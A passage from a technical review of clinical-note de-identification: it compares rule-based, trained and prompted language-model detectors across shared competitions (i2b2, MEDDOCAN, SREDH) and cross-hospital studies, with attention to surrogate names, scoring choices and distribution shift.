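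The groups also overlap. Wellner's leading system used patterns both as features and to catch standard items such as dates directly, which is close to what Hara did. The order at the top is partly luck. The organisers tested each gap by randomly swapping two systems' outputs on whole records thousands of times and counting how often a larger gap appeared. By that test, the first four runs did not differ significantly on F1.

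Guillen's entry came last, and its result deserves the most caution. It was the only entry made purely of rules. It used a sentence's position in the record, patterns for dates and ID numbers, cues such as "Mr." and "live in", and the tense of verbs, but no dictionaries of names. MIT deid and Philter are very different because both depend on large word lists. Guillen's result covers only one set of rules without such lists, so it doesn't show how a rule-based tool with good lists would have done.

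### What the best systems missed in 2006

Recall varied more than precision across the sixteen runs. Uzuner and colleagues attributed this to the patterns that almost every team used. Precision stays high because a pattern is usually right when it matches. But clinical notes are full of misspellings and odd abbreviations that no pattern covers.

Locations were the hardest type, and every run scored below 80% F1 on them. The best run on locations, one of Wellner's, missed 38 of the 119 in the test records entirely, caught only part of seven and labelled five as hospitals. The training records had only 144 locations. Locations also have few cue words, whereas "admitted to" and "transferred to" often come before a hospital's name.

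More surprisingly, most runs scored below 90% on phone numbers, which ought to suit patterns well. Rules can miss numbers when people don't keep to a fixed format. Aramaki's run, the best on phone numbers, still missed "(692) 673 3025", a pager number written "917070-7689", and the extensions in "678-233-5033, x549" and "160-6305, x2644". The extensions are the same sort of item as the "x4471" in the nursing line discussed earlier.

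The organisers' choice of F1 also shaped the ranking. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* tested its recall-first system on the same 220 records. Compared with the seven teams of 2006, the system would have ranked first on recall and last on precision, with an F1 more than 20 points below the winner's.

### How surrogate names tilt the comparison

The 2006 organisers deliberately made their task harder. They created most surrogate names by shuffling the syllables of real ones, which produced names such as "Valtawnprinceel Community Memorial Hospital" and "Girresnet, Diedreo A". They also gave some patients and doctors the names of diseases, treatments and medical tests. They expected dictionaries to do worse on these records than on real ones, but reasoned that a system able to find strange and ambiguous names could easily add a dictionary later for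 the ordinary ones.

The organisers' counts show the size of the change. The first pair of columns below gives the share of names with at least one word that is not in any dictionary. The second pair gives the share with a word that also appears as ordinary text elsewhere in the same record.

| Type of name | Word in no dictionary, real notes | Same, competition notes | Word also ordinary text, real notes | Same, competition notes |
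|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 34% | 80% | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| Doctors | 43% | 85% | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| Locations | 30% | 69% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Hospitals | 65% | 91% | 29.8% | 32.0% |

A complete dictionary would have contained every word of about two-thirds of the patients' names in the real notes, but of only a fifth of those in the competition notes. The random split made the test records slightly easier than the training records. In the test records, 66% of patients' names had a word outside the dictionary, so a dictionary could fully cover about a third.

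The invented names would have been a heavy handicap for a dictionary-based tool such as deid, but no such tool took part. Guillen's system, the only rule-based entry, used no dictionaries, and the trained systems that did use them had plenty of other evidence. The invented names therefore cannot explain why Guillen's system came last. The names borrowed from medicine may have contributed, since her system had the worst score on words with two meanings. The handicap matters more when using the 2006 ranking to judge rule-based tools in general, because the test notes would have been unfair to the kind that hospitals use.

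Surrogates distorted the results of trained detectors too. Aramaki's system was trained a second time using each word's most common label, on the assumption that a word usually has the same label throughout a record. That is sensible for real notes, where few doctors' names are also common words. But the competition records included "DRS. RIGHT AND SIGNS", whose names appeared mostly as ordinary words, and the technique lowered recall. It might well have helped on the original text.

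The bias was in the opposite direction for locations. A made-up town name is almost never an English word, so replacing the real towns removed most of the natural ambiguity. Systems still did worst on locations, which suggests that real ones could be even harder, at least for a system that doesn't use a list of local places.

Dates, phone numbers and ID numbers were affected much less. The organisers replaced each digit with a random one and kept the exact layout, including details such as a nurse's unusual way of writing an extension. The failures on phone numbers are therefore better evidence about real notes than the successes on patients' names.

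Surrogates could instead favour dictionaries if organisers drew them from a public list of names such as the census. A detector with the same list would recognise every surrogate, even those that replaced a misspelling or a rare foreign name. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) reports that the organisers of the 2014 and 2016 competitions made realistic surrogates with software and then corrected them by hand. This is probably fairer than shuffling syllables, but the direction of any remaining bias is hard to judge without the original names.

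Organisers can't simply keep the real identifiers. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* used a corpus from the Medical University of South Carolina that still contained the real identifiers, and its developers could not share it for that reason. Even after replacement, any real identifier that every annotator overlooked remains in the text.

### 2014: finer categories and a hybrid winner

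The next i2b2 competition used longitudinal records, with several notes per patient over months or years. Its 1,304 notes came from two large hospitals and described patients with diabetes. The organisers divided the eight types of identifier used in 2006 into more than 20, with separate labels for details such as street, city and zip code. They also added professions and all ages. Ten teams submitted 22 runs.

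The main score required an exact match and the right label, so labelling a doctor's name as a patient's counted as an error even though it leaked nothing. This scoring could also penalise a system for how it split text into words. Some notes contained strings such as "Dr.Smith" with no space, and a detector that could only label the whole string could not mark "Smith" correctly.

The 2014 winner reached an F1 of 93.6%, with 96.5% precision and 90.9% recall. Yogarajan and colleagues count three teams above 90%. The 98% reached in 2006 came from word-by-word scoring on eight types pooled together, so the drop doesn't show that the field got worse. Scored by words, the 2014 winner had 96.1%.

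The system was a hybrid that used rules for some types of identifier and conditional random fields for others, a design the 2006 organisers had ranked second. *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records* reports that the top three systems in 2014 were all hybrids. The usual argument for dividing the work this way is that some types of identifier are too rare for a classifier to learn but have a fixed form that rules can match. The 790 training notes support this, since they contained only eight fax numbers, four email addresses and two web addresses.

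That argument can hardly explain the ranking, however, because fax numbers, email addresses and web addresses together made up only three of the 11,462 identifiers in the test notes. A system could have missed them all without changing its rank. Dates made up 43%, so a detector that found every date and nothing else would have had an F1 of about 61%. Professions and locations were the hardest types in 2014, but missing every profession would have lowered recall by less than two points. Zip codes, ages and phone numbers were among the easier types. Rules that helped the winner must have helped with common types such as dates or record numbers. By 2020, the hybrids had lost their lead to trained detectors without hand-written rules, which had passed 95% on the same notes.

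### Three things called rules

The 2014 entries also show that systems described as using "rules" can differ widely. Liu's team wrote a single pattern for each of a few standard types, such as phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses. Dehghan's team combined dictionaries with more elaborate rules. The study of rule-based methods compares both with its own rule set, which a program learned from the training notes.

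| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Types counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: one pattern per standard type | 97.9% | 1.6% | 3.2% | All |
| Dehghan: dictionaries and detailed rules | 89.7% | 85.9% | 87.5% | Some |
| Simple starting patterns for the learned rules | 69.3% | 33.5% | 45.2% | All |
| The same patterns plus 43 learned rules | 91.9% | 90.4% | 91.1% | All |

Liu's recall of 1.6% amounts to about 188 identifiers. The test notes contained 218 phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses, or 1.9% of all identifiers. If the patterns looked only for those three types, they found about 86% of them, and the precision implies about four false alarms. That is respectable for one component of a hybrid. Quoting the 3.2% as the score of "a rule-based system" would be misleading, because it would compare one component with complete systems.

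Dehghan's figure is flattering in the opposite way, because it leaves out the types of identifier that the rules didn't attempt. Nobody has published how many hours the dictionaries and rules took to write, which a hospital would need to know before copying the approach.

The rule-learning program first tagged the text using rough patterns, such as one that tagged any word "Hospital" as part of a hospital's name. It then compared these tags with the correct ones and generated possible corrections for each error, such as "if this word is X and the previous word has n letters, change tag A to tag B". It tried every candidate on the whole training set, kept the one that most reduced the total number of errors, and repeated this on the corrected tags. After 43 rounds it had 43 rules in a fixed order.

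With an F1 of 91.1%, those rules would have come fourth or better in 2014. Their recall was within about half a point of the winner's, and almost all of the gap was in precision. Hand-written rules are therefore not the only alternative to a statistical model. But this rule set needed the same 790 labelled notes as a trained detector, and it also used parts of speech and guesses at names from trained language software. It is rule-based in the sense that a person can read its list of corrections, but the list doesn't show why the language software took a word for a name.

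### 2016: psychiatric records

The 2016 competition, known as CEGS N-GRID, used about 1,000 initial psychiatric evaluations with surrogate identifiers, according to Harvard Medical School's *National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2)*. These notes are longer than most and say more about the patient's life. In the standard track, teams trained on some of the records and the organisers tested them on the rest. (A separate track ran existing systems on the records without any retraining, and scores there were much lower.)

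The best system came from the Harbin Institute of Technology's graduate school in Shenzhen and scored an F1 of 91.4%. Seven teams scored above 80%, and the tenth-ranked team scored 71.8%. Yogarajan and colleagues report that nearly all the teams used hybrid systems and that the leading ones included neural networks.

Almost everyone entered a hybrid, so the type of system cannot explain a spread of 20 points. What the teams put into their hybrids evidently mattered more than whether they combined rules with a trained detector. The same caution applies to 2014, when hybrids took the top places but were also common among the other entrants.

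Dates and ages were the easiest types to detect, while professions, locations and ID numbers were the hardest. Professions have no fixed format, and no list of them is complete. In two invented examples, a patient may be "a retired teacher" in one note and someone who "used to run the bakery with his brother" in another. A dictionary of job titles could catch only the first. Such remarks are common in psychiatric histories and can identify a person about as well as a name can. The holders of this corpus have since withdrawn it over privacy concerns.

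### MEDDOCAN: high scores on invented data

Organisers elsewhere adapted the format to other languages. A Japanese competition in 2012 used fabricated medical reports. The largest effort outside English for some years was MEDDOCAN, a 2019 competition on Spanish texts in which 18 teams submitted 63 runs. *Automatic De-Identification of Medical Texts in Spanish*, by Marimon, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, describes its corpus of 1,000 clinical case studies. A doctor selected the cases, and records specialists added identifiers to them. Teams built their systems with 750 cases, and the organisers scored them on the other 250.

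A team from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence won with an F1 of 97.0% under strict scoring. The leading systems all used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The organisers' baseline memorised every identifier in the 750 cases and marked the same strings wherever they appeared in the test. It found half of the identifiers, but nearly two-thirds of its marks were wrong, giving it an F1 of 42.7%.

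The baseline that scored 43% had no patterns, cue words or outside dictionaries, so it was much weaker than any tool a hospital would use. Comparing it with the neural networks' 97% is therefore not a fair test of rules against neural networks. The baseline does show that a list of known identifiers gets about halfway on its own.

The corpus was probably easier than real notes. Its 250 test cases contained 502 patients' names, 501 staff names and 249 email addresses, or about two, two and one per case. Real records are much less regular; the 2014 test notes had one email address in 514 documents. The specialists seem to have inserted a standard block of details into most cases, which a neural network learns quickly. One team found every patient's name in the test with no false alarms.

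Even so, no system caught everything. The winner's recall was 96.9%, which leaves about 173 of the 5,661 identifiers in 250 cases unmatched, although some of these were partly found or given the wrong label. To see how high recall could go, Marimon and colleagues also combined 21 runs, counting anything that any of them flagged. This raised recall to 98.9% but lowered precision to 71%. They chose the runs by looking at the test answers, so a hospital could not expect recall this high from the same method.

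No run correctly marked a patient's "three deaf-mute brothers and another with low vision" or the description "business administration student" (both translated here from Spanish). Neither contains a name, a number or a place. They resemble the revealing job title in the HHS guidance and the professions that systems had so much trouble detecting in 2014 and 2016. Part of the difficulty is agreeing on what should be marked. For example, three teams marked a former textile worker's occupation, which the gold standard had left out.

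Two teams had perfect scores on the 750 cases they were given but dropped to 93.8% and 90.0% on the test, which suggests that their systems had memorised the answers. Without held-back cases, these teams would have appeared to be the best in the field. The rankings also depended on the scoring method. When the organisers ignored identifier types and merged neighbouring spans, so that a name split in two by a comma counted as one item, the team in seventh place rose to second.

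### Language models take over the competitions

The most recent series comes from the SREDH Consortium, a group that works on health data, and partners in Taiwan. Its 2023 competition drew 291 teams. Dai, Mir and colleagues report on it in *Leveraging large language models for the deidentification and temporal normalization*, and a companion article, *When AI Knows Too Much*, summarises the methods. The data were 3,244 pathology reports with surrogate identifiers, and the teams also had to convert dates into a standard form.

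Some entries still used rules. The proceedings' contents list, published by Schweitzer Online, includes a purely rule-based entry, a comparison of rules with a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and an entry that combined two models' outputs by voting. In this competition, the latest to include both rules and learned models, the leading teams relied on decoder-only transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or on pipelines that combined a language model with rules.

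The organisers also trained models from Pythia, an open family of language models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Larger models did better up to a point, but those with more than about six billion weights sometimes did worse than smaller ones, probably because a few thousand reports were too few to train them well. The best Pythia model matched the top teams on micro-F1, which pools all the identifiers, but fell behind on macro-F1, which counts each type equally. This gap means that the model did well on common types and poorly on rare ones. *When AI Knows Too Much* suggests combining models with rules as one remedy, much as the 2014 teams had done for fax numbers and email addresses.

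The 2025 competition asked teams to transcribe medical conversations and then find the sensitive details in them. *Leveraging State-of-the-Art LLMs for the De-identification of Sensitive Health Information* reports that all 246 teams used large language models for the second part. With no other kind of entry left, the results only rank the teams' uses of language models against each other and don't show whether rules would have done better or worse.

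The scores were low, with a best macro-F1 of 71.0% and an average of 27.0%. This is partly because a detector has little chance of catching a surname garbled in transcription, and partly because failures on rare types pull down a macro average. But the gap between the best team and the average one is wider than any gap between kinds of system in the earlier competitions. Saying that a system uses a language model is now as uninformative as calling it "hybrid" was in 2016.

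### The conditions every entrant shared

All the rankings above come from tests that suited trained detectors. In the standard tracks, the organisers took the training and test notes from the same collection, and in 2006 they divided the records at random. A trained detector could therefore learn the writing conventions of the hospital whose notes it would be tested on. Almost all of the 2006 records gave patients' names with a title, such as "Mr. Smith" or "Ms. Jane Doe", rather than simply "Bill" or "Sam Smith", so a detector could rely heavily on the title. Several teams also used the standard headers and footers of that hospital's summaries, where doctors' names and dates appear in known places.

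Uzuner and colleagues had a practical reason to doubt that the competition scores would carry over to new text. They had put a demonstration program on the web that used methods very similar to those in the competition. It did well on their test data but had "occasional serious lapses" when visitors tried their own examples.

The organisers also supplied the labels for free. Each team in 2014 received 17,405 marked identifiers, whereas a hospital without labels has to produce its own or borrow a detector trained on another hospital's. Teams writing rules got the same notes, but the notes saved them less work. MEDDOCAN gave its entrants almost two months, and Meystre and colleagues estimated that a good set of rules takes months to write, so a rule-based team would have needed to start with most of its rules already written.

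The entrants also don't represent the tools on the market, so a hospital choosing between two commercial products is unlikely to find either in these rankings. Of the 18 teams in MEDDOCAN, 17 were from universities or public institutes or had no affiliation, and one was from a company.

Every competition also scored its systems once, on a fixed set of notes. Hospitals open new buildings, replace their pagers and redesign their forms, and a detector has to keep up. Aramaki's system missed "x549", one of the 58 phone numbers in the 2006 test. In a working hospital the same format could turn up every day, and the number of misses would depend on how soon somebody noticed and how long the repair took, neither of which the competitions measured.

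## What happened when the same tools met another hospital's notes

Few hospitals write notes like the ones a de-identifier's developers worked with. Staff elsewhere format dates differently, abbreviate different ward names and paste in different templates. This difference between the text used to develop a detector and the text it processes in use is called distribution shift. The competitions' standard tracks largely avoided it, but a smaller set of studies ran existing tools on notes from elsewhere. Scores usually fell, though by very different amounts and for different reasons.

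### Veterans' notes, 2012

In 2012 Ferrández and colleagues ran the five tools, as supplied by their developers, on the 225 veterans' documents. The documents were a random sample from a set covering the service's 100 most common note types, and contained 5,416 identifiers. The two machine-learning tools, MIST and HIDE, are conditional random fields trained on the discharge summaries from the 2006 competition.

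The researchers then retrained MIST and HIDE on the veterans' notes. They split the documents into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The table gives results under partial matching.

| Tool | Recall | Precision | Recall after local retraining | Precision after local retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Scrubber (rules) | 65% | 32% | | |
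| MeDS (rules) | 78% | 45% | | |
| MIT deid (rules) | 64% | 81% | | |
| MIST (trained) | 46% | 95% | 70% | 96% |
| HIDE (trained) | 49% | 89% | 76% | 95% |

As supplied, the rule-based tools found more identifiers and the trained tools raised fewer false alarms. More than half of MeDS's alarms were false. MIT deid fits this pattern less well, because its recall was 15 points higher than HIDE's and its precision was not far below.

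Retraining helped a great deal overall, but about nine-tenths of the gain came from dates and the names of clinics, wards and other healthcare units, which together made up almost three-quarters of all the identifiers. Recall on dates rose from a little over 70% to a little over 90%. Recall on the names of healthcare units rose from 9% to 55% for MIST and 61% for HIDE.

Retraining did not improve the detection of patient names. MIST found 51% of them before and after, and HIDE's share fell from 54% to 51%. MeDS found 99% with no prior exposure to veterans' notes.

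One reason is that the 225 documents contained only 206 patient names, compared with 2,547 dates, so each round of training had about 185 names to learn from. The other reason is that MIST and HIDE, in their default form, use the shape of a word and three or four words on either side, but no list of names, so they have to recognise an unfamiliar surname from those clues alone. MeDS has lists of about 280,000 personal names, which probably include a veteran's surname even if no training note contains it. It also looks for markers such as "Mr." and, where a report has a labelled header, takes the patient's name from there and searches the text for near spellings. The gap therefore reflects dictionaries as much as learning, and the developers of a trained tool can add dictionaries as features, as the leading teams of 2006 did.

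Partial matching also makes the rules look better here. If a tool has to cover the whole identifier, MeDS's recall on patient names drops from 99% to 69%, which is still well above HIDE's 51%. Across all identifiers, however, the retrained tools do better, with recall of 67% to 73% against 32% to 36% for the rule-based tools. Dates explain much of this, because the veterans' system writes them in the form "Jan 09, 2000@07:54:32" and all three rule-based tools caught only part of that string. A leftover time of day is hardly a serious leak, so the stricter figure probably understates how well the rules protected patients.

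Retraining also made HIDE worse at finding social security numbers. Its recall on them fell from 87% to 62%, or from about 14 of the 16 in the veterans' notes to 10. Ferrández and colleagues had replaced the 2006 examples with local ones instead of adding to them, and the 2006 notes held 4,809 ID numbers of various kinds.

### Formats, vocabulary and unspecified identifiers

The tools missed identifiers on the veterans' notes for at least three reasons, which recur in every later test and need different repairs.

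The tools missed some identifiers because their formats were new. A person can easily see the date in "Jan 09, 2000@07:54:32", but no rule covered that layout and the 2006 notes had no examples of it. The tools also missed telephone numbers with country codes.

Other errors came from words that were in neither the tool's lists nor its training notes, typically the names of companies and clubs. MeDS and MIT deid have lists of several hundred companies, yet no tool found more than half of the organisations outside health care.

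The remaining group consists of local identifiers that the tools had not been set up to find. All five tools always missed "MH" (mental health), "ECF" (extended care facility) and "ENT" (ear, nose and throat). Ferrández and colleagues had asked their annotators to mark every healthcare unit, down to "ICU" and "the clinic", and they concede that others might not count such terms as identifying. The tools' developers evidently did not. Healthcare units made up 27% of the identifiers, so a tool that ignored them on purpose could not have scored above 73% recall. A better algorithm would not raise a score that is low because developers and annotators disagree about what counts as identifying.

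### Psychiatric records that no entrant had seen, 2016

The 2016 competition tested the same problem directly in its "sight unseen" track, where nine teams ran their existing systems, unchanged, on 600 psychiatric records of a kind they had not worked with. Under the planned timetable, published by Harvard Medical School, teams would receive the records on 6 June and submit results by 10 June. Labelled training notes for the standard track were to come out the day after that deadline, and teams would then have two months to prepare.

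The best F1 in the unseen track was 79.9%, compared with 91.4% in the standard track. The standard track's higher score reflects both labelled notes from the same source and two months of work, and the effect of each can't be separated using these two scores. A hospital that plans to install a competition's winning system unchanged can therefore learn little from its score about how well it will work on the hospital's own notes.

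One team's entries suggest that systems may keep their ranking on another hospital's notes even when their scores drop. *A hybrid approach to automatic de-identification of psychiatric notes* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that came second in both the unseen and standard tracks. The team ran it unchanged, as a conditional random field, in the unseen track, then adapted it with rules and outside data for the standard track.

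### From Boston to Florida, 2019

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, tested one system on notes from two hospital groups. They used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries forward a summary of what it has read, with a conditional random field on top to choose the tags. They trained it on three-quarters of the notes from the 2014 competition. On the remaining quarter, its F1 was 95.5% under strict scoring. On 200 notes from the University of Florida's health system, its F1 fell to 85.7% and its recall fell from 94.0% to 82.7%.

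Policy differences explain less of this drop than they did for the veterans' notes, because Yang and colleagues first merged or removed several categories so that both sets of labels followed the same definitions. The score of 95.5% is slightly inflated, because they had used the same quarter to choose some of the network's settings.

They then tried several repairs, with 3,506 labelled identifiers from 233 Florida notes.

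| What the network had | Strict recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 notes only | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| 2014 notes, plus parts of speech and word shapes | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| The same, plus lists of names, cities and Florida staff | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Florida notes only, with the same extras | 89.9% | 92.0% |
| 2014 and Florida notes merged, with the same extras | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| 2014 notes first, then further training on Florida notes, with the same extras | 91.1% | 92.9% |

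The 3,506 local labels helped the network more than 20,584 labels from elsewhere. Once it had the local labels, adding the 2014 notes raised F1 by less than a point, though it raised recall by between one and two points. Yang and colleagues recommend training on the 2014 notes first and the Florida notes second, because this approach has the highest F1 and takes less time. A hospital that cares most about leaks might prefer the network trained on both sets merged, which missed slightly fewer identifiers. Lists of names and places raised recall by two points without any local labelling.

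Even the best version, which found 98% of dates, matched only 50% of institutions and 42% of cities exactly. It also missed all four web and email addresses in the test. The 2014 training notes had only six such addresses, and the Florida training notes had none.

### How many local labels are enough

A hospital that has to label its own notes will want to know how many to label. In a Google study, *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020), Hartman, Howell and colleagues trained a similar network on one collection of notes and tested it on others. All the notes contained surrogates instead of real identifiers.

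Without customisation, the results ranged from excellent to poor. A network trained on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, had 99.7% recall on the database's heart-ultrasound reports but 65.7% on its radiology reports. A network trained on the 2014 competition notes had 76.6% recall and 60.5% precision on the nursing notes that MIT deid's developers had used to tune it.

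The very low radiology score was almost entirely due to the format of one item. Of the 597 misses, 577 were the seven-digit record number at the top of every report. One simple rule for that number raised recall to 99.4%.

On the nursing notes, 272 of 441 misses were locations, mostly "MICU" (medical intensive care unit), "cath lab" and similar terms. The annotators had labelled both collections under the same guidelines, so the policy did cover wards here. The network missed the abbreviations because they were not in the 2014 notes it was trained on. Excluding locations, recall was 89.1%. A list of local wards would have recovered many of the 272, but not the other 169 misses.

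Name detection carried over better than detection of most other types of identifier. Networks trained on the 2014 notes or the MIMIC discharge summaries found at least 92% of names in every other collection except that of the 2006 competition. Networks trained on the 2006 notes found between 54% and 86% of names elsewhere. Hartman and colleagues blame the surrogate names in the 2006 notes, which the organisers made by shuffling syllables, because a network learns little about real names from examples such as "DALEJESC, OIE". MIST and HIDE were trained on the same notes before their first run on the veterans' documents, which probably explains some of their poor initial results on patient names, but it can't explain their failure to improve after retraining.

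The researchers then gave a network trained on the 2014 notes a growing number of labelled names from the new collection. It outperformed the uncustomised network after about 20 names on radiology reports, about 80 on discharge summaries and about 100 on nursing notes. On the discharge summaries, it matched full customisation after about 1,000 names, and adding more brought little gain.

How much an annotator must read to find this many names depends on how often names occur. At the rates in these collections, an annotator would find 80 names in about 10 discharge summaries, but would have to read about 50 radiology reports to find 20. The nursing notes average one name in every four notes, so finding 100 names would mean reading nearly 400 notes. These notes contain only about 600 names in total, and the network was still improving when there were no more labeled names to train on.

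Hartman and colleagues also tried a fix that needs no labels. Networks of this kind start from word vectors, lists of numbers that another program has computed for each word from a large body of plain text. Replacing general-purpose vectors with ones computed from two million MIMIC notes raised recall on the nursing notes from 76.2% to 81.8%. Yang and colleagues had instead found that vectors from general web text beat vectors from MIMIC. The two results are compatible because Yang and colleagues tested on notes from a different hospital group, while Hartman and colleagues tested mostly on MIMIC notes. Unlabelled text seems to help when there is plenty of it and it comes from the hospital where the detector will run. Vectors from smaller sets of MIMIC notes, matched to each type of note, did worse than the vectors from all two million because they lacked too many words.

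### Six tools on four collections, 2024

Studies that each test a different tool on different notes are hard to compare, so some researchers have turned to shared software. *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) presents one such library. *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification Natural Language Processing* (Heider and Meystre, 2024) describes a pipeline that runs any set of tools on any set of notes and scores them the same way. Heider and Meystre used it to test six free tools without retraining them. The notes came from the 2006, 2014 and 2016 competitions and from the Medical University of South Carolina, where the two had worked on a collection of 728 notes of eight types.

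No tool was best everywhere. CliniDeID and NeuroNER had the highest recall over all types of identifier, while CliniDeID and Philter led on some individual types. For names, where a mark had to cover the whole name to count, average recall over the four collections ranged widely:

| Tool | Average recall on names |
|---|---|
| CliniDeID | 95.9% |
| NLM Scrubber | 88.1% |
| NeuroNER | 84.1% |
| MIST | 66.9% |
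| MIT deid | 48.8% |

MIT deid's developers had measured recall above 97% for full names, even without their lists of local patients and staff. Some of the difference comes from scoring. Heider and Meystre note that deid did better on names under partial matching, so it often found only part of a name. The 2006 notes also contain many invented names that are not on any census list. Still, deid and MIST, which are both old and unmaintained, varied more from one collection to another than the other four tools did. Deid uses rules and MIST is trained, so the variation does not line up with the type of detector.

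Heider and Meystre also helped develop CliniDeID, the tool that performed best. They published their code, and anyone with access to the competition notes can repeat most of the comparison.

The type of detector did not predict speed either. MIST, a trained model, processed about 25 notes a second, while the rule-based MIT deid and Philter each processed about 1.4 and CliniDeID processed 1.0, although rules are commonly believed to be faster than trained models.

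### Speed, unfamiliar names and unfamiliar notes, 2026

Large language models have greatly widened the range of speeds. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) measured this range in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* and also tested what happens when the identifiers change. They trained several small and medium-sized models on 1,000 MIMIC discharge summaries with American surrogate identifiers. They did not train the two large models, which had 70 and 72 billion weights, but gave them written instructions and one example.

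They then changed the surrogates so that the names, addresses, telephone numbers and other details followed the conventions of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali speakers, but kept the notes in English. The last column gives the lowest and highest recall across the five language groups.

| Detector | Words per second | Precision | Recall, American identifiers | Recall, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
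| Presidio (Microsoft's toolkit) | 4,931 | 61% | 91% | 85–94% |
| pyDeid (rules) | 4,490 | 67% | 68% | 58–66% |
| ClinicalBERT (small, trained) | 2,446 | 99% | 99% | 84–97% |
| BERT (small, trained) | 2,048 | 99% | 99% | 75–83% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights (trained) | 423 | 97% | 97% | 76–91% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights (prompted) | 10 | 75% | 97% | 95–97% |

The prompted model took more than three and a half hours for 100 notes that BERT finished in about a minute. It also raised many more false alarms. But it was the only one whose recall barely moved when the names changed, while BERT went from missing one identifier in a hundred to missing about one in five. (The last column is lenient to Presidio and pyDeid, because it counts only the types of identifier that they try to find.)

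Recall fell much less when the notes changed but the style of the identifiers stayed the same. Zambare and colleagues also had 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta, some of them scanned or handwritten. BERT had 98% recall on the letters when trained on the discharge summaries, and 98% recall on the discharge summaries when trained on the letters. The drop was probably smaller than the one Yang and colleagues found between Boston and Florida because the same program, with the same American settings, had generated the identifiers in both collections, so the names and telephone numbers were familiar to BERT even though the sentences were new. The test therefore shows that BERT can handle a new kind of note, but it is little evidence of how well BERT would handle another hospital's real identifiers.

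Some larger models did worse on the same test. Qwen with 7 billion weights, trained on the set of about 160 letters, found only 64% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries.

The loss on foreign names was easy to repair. The researchers retrained BERT on notes with surrogates from all the language groups and several varieties of English, and its recall rose above 99% on each. To check that it had not just memorised the new names, they left one group at a time out of training and tested on that group, and recall was between 97.5% and 99.7%. Annotators did not have to label anything new, because the program that inserted the surrogates could also mark their positions. However, the same program supplied the names for both training and testing, and for some languages it draws on a small pool.

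Recall did not differ consistently between men's and women's names. Most differences were under five points, though the Qwen models had a larger one on French names. Even a five-point gap matters when it applies to every woman or every man in a database, so a hospital would do well to repeat this comparison on its own patients' names.

### Texas Children's Hospital, 2026

Palacios and colleagues compared prompted models with several older kinds of detector on notes that none of the systems had been built for. The 100 notes from the hospital's cancer service contained 5,322 labelled identifiers.

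| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns (regular expressions) only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| General name-finder plus patterns | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed (trained) | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (prompted) | 96.0% | 88.3% |

The patterns did well for such simple rules because 72% of the identifiers were dates. Stanford's TiDE had a recall of 75.9% when run without its usual list of patient details. The language models had no such list either, so the comparison is a fair test of finding identifiers from the text alone, but it is unfair to TiDE as a product that normally uses the list.

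TiDE did better on a second set of notes from the same hospital, 49 neurology notes with mostly standard identifiers and few local ones. It had the highest recall of any system, 97.6%, and the best language model's lead in F1 shrank to about three points. Giving TiDE its list did not improve its results on these notes, so Palacios and colleagues conclude that the missing list does not explain the language models' advantage. That is less certain for the cancer notes, where TiDE missed many more identifiers and the list could have helped more.

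So the advantage of prompted models depended heavily on what the notes contained. On the cancer notes, TiDE found every medical record number but only 65% of places and 16% of the identifiers grouped as "other", such as internal codes. The four best language models averaged 48 percentage points more than TiDE on these other identifiers, but still found only 50% to 78% of them.

The misses clustered in notes with many local identifiers. DeepSeek V3.2 had 98.3% recall, and the notes averaged 53 identifiers each. If its misses had fallen at random, about 40% of notes would have had none. The actual share was about 60%, and no model exceeded 65%.

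These local items are the clearest example of identifiers that nobody had specified. Of the 61 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed with a prompt based on Safe Harbor, 38 were institution abbreviations, 15 were building or facility names, and eight were department and clinic codes. The longer prompt, which mentioned the first two groups but not the department codes, recovered 48 of the 61.

The annotators also missed local identifiers such as "WT MAIN OR", an operating room, even though an oncologist and an informatics specialist had trained them to mark such terms. An expert confirmed that 49 apparent false alarms were real identifiers, which included only 22 different terms. Marking those terms wherever they occurred in ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531.

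This correction changed which prompt looked best. On those ten notes, the Safe Harbor prompt had 97.2% recall against the original labels but 84.7% against the corrected ones, while the prompt that named local identifiers had 98.0% against the corrected labels. A hospital that relied on the original labels would therefore have chosen the prompt that missed more identifiers. The size of the gap is not typical, because the ten notes were the ones where the models' output differed most from the annotators' labels, and the 22 terms were ones the models had flagged.

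### What each repair costs

None of these studies recorded how many hours a repair took. Ferrández and colleagues suggested that later work compare adapting rules with labelling notes, and that question is still open. But the kinds of work involved are clear enough to compare.

| What is new | Rules | Trained detector | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Write a pattern | Label local examples, or add a pattern beside the detector | Often nothing, otherwise add an example |
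| Vocabulary | Extend the lists and keep them current | Train on more varied surrogates, or label local notes | Usually nothing |
| Identifiers nobody specified | Decide on a policy, then list the terms | Decide on a policy, relabel the training notes and retrain | Decide on a policy, then describe the type |

A hand-written pattern is usually the best way to handle a new format that is regular. A single rule for the record number recovered about a third of all the identifiers in the radiology reports. Labelling examples makes more sense when the variation is hard to describe simply.

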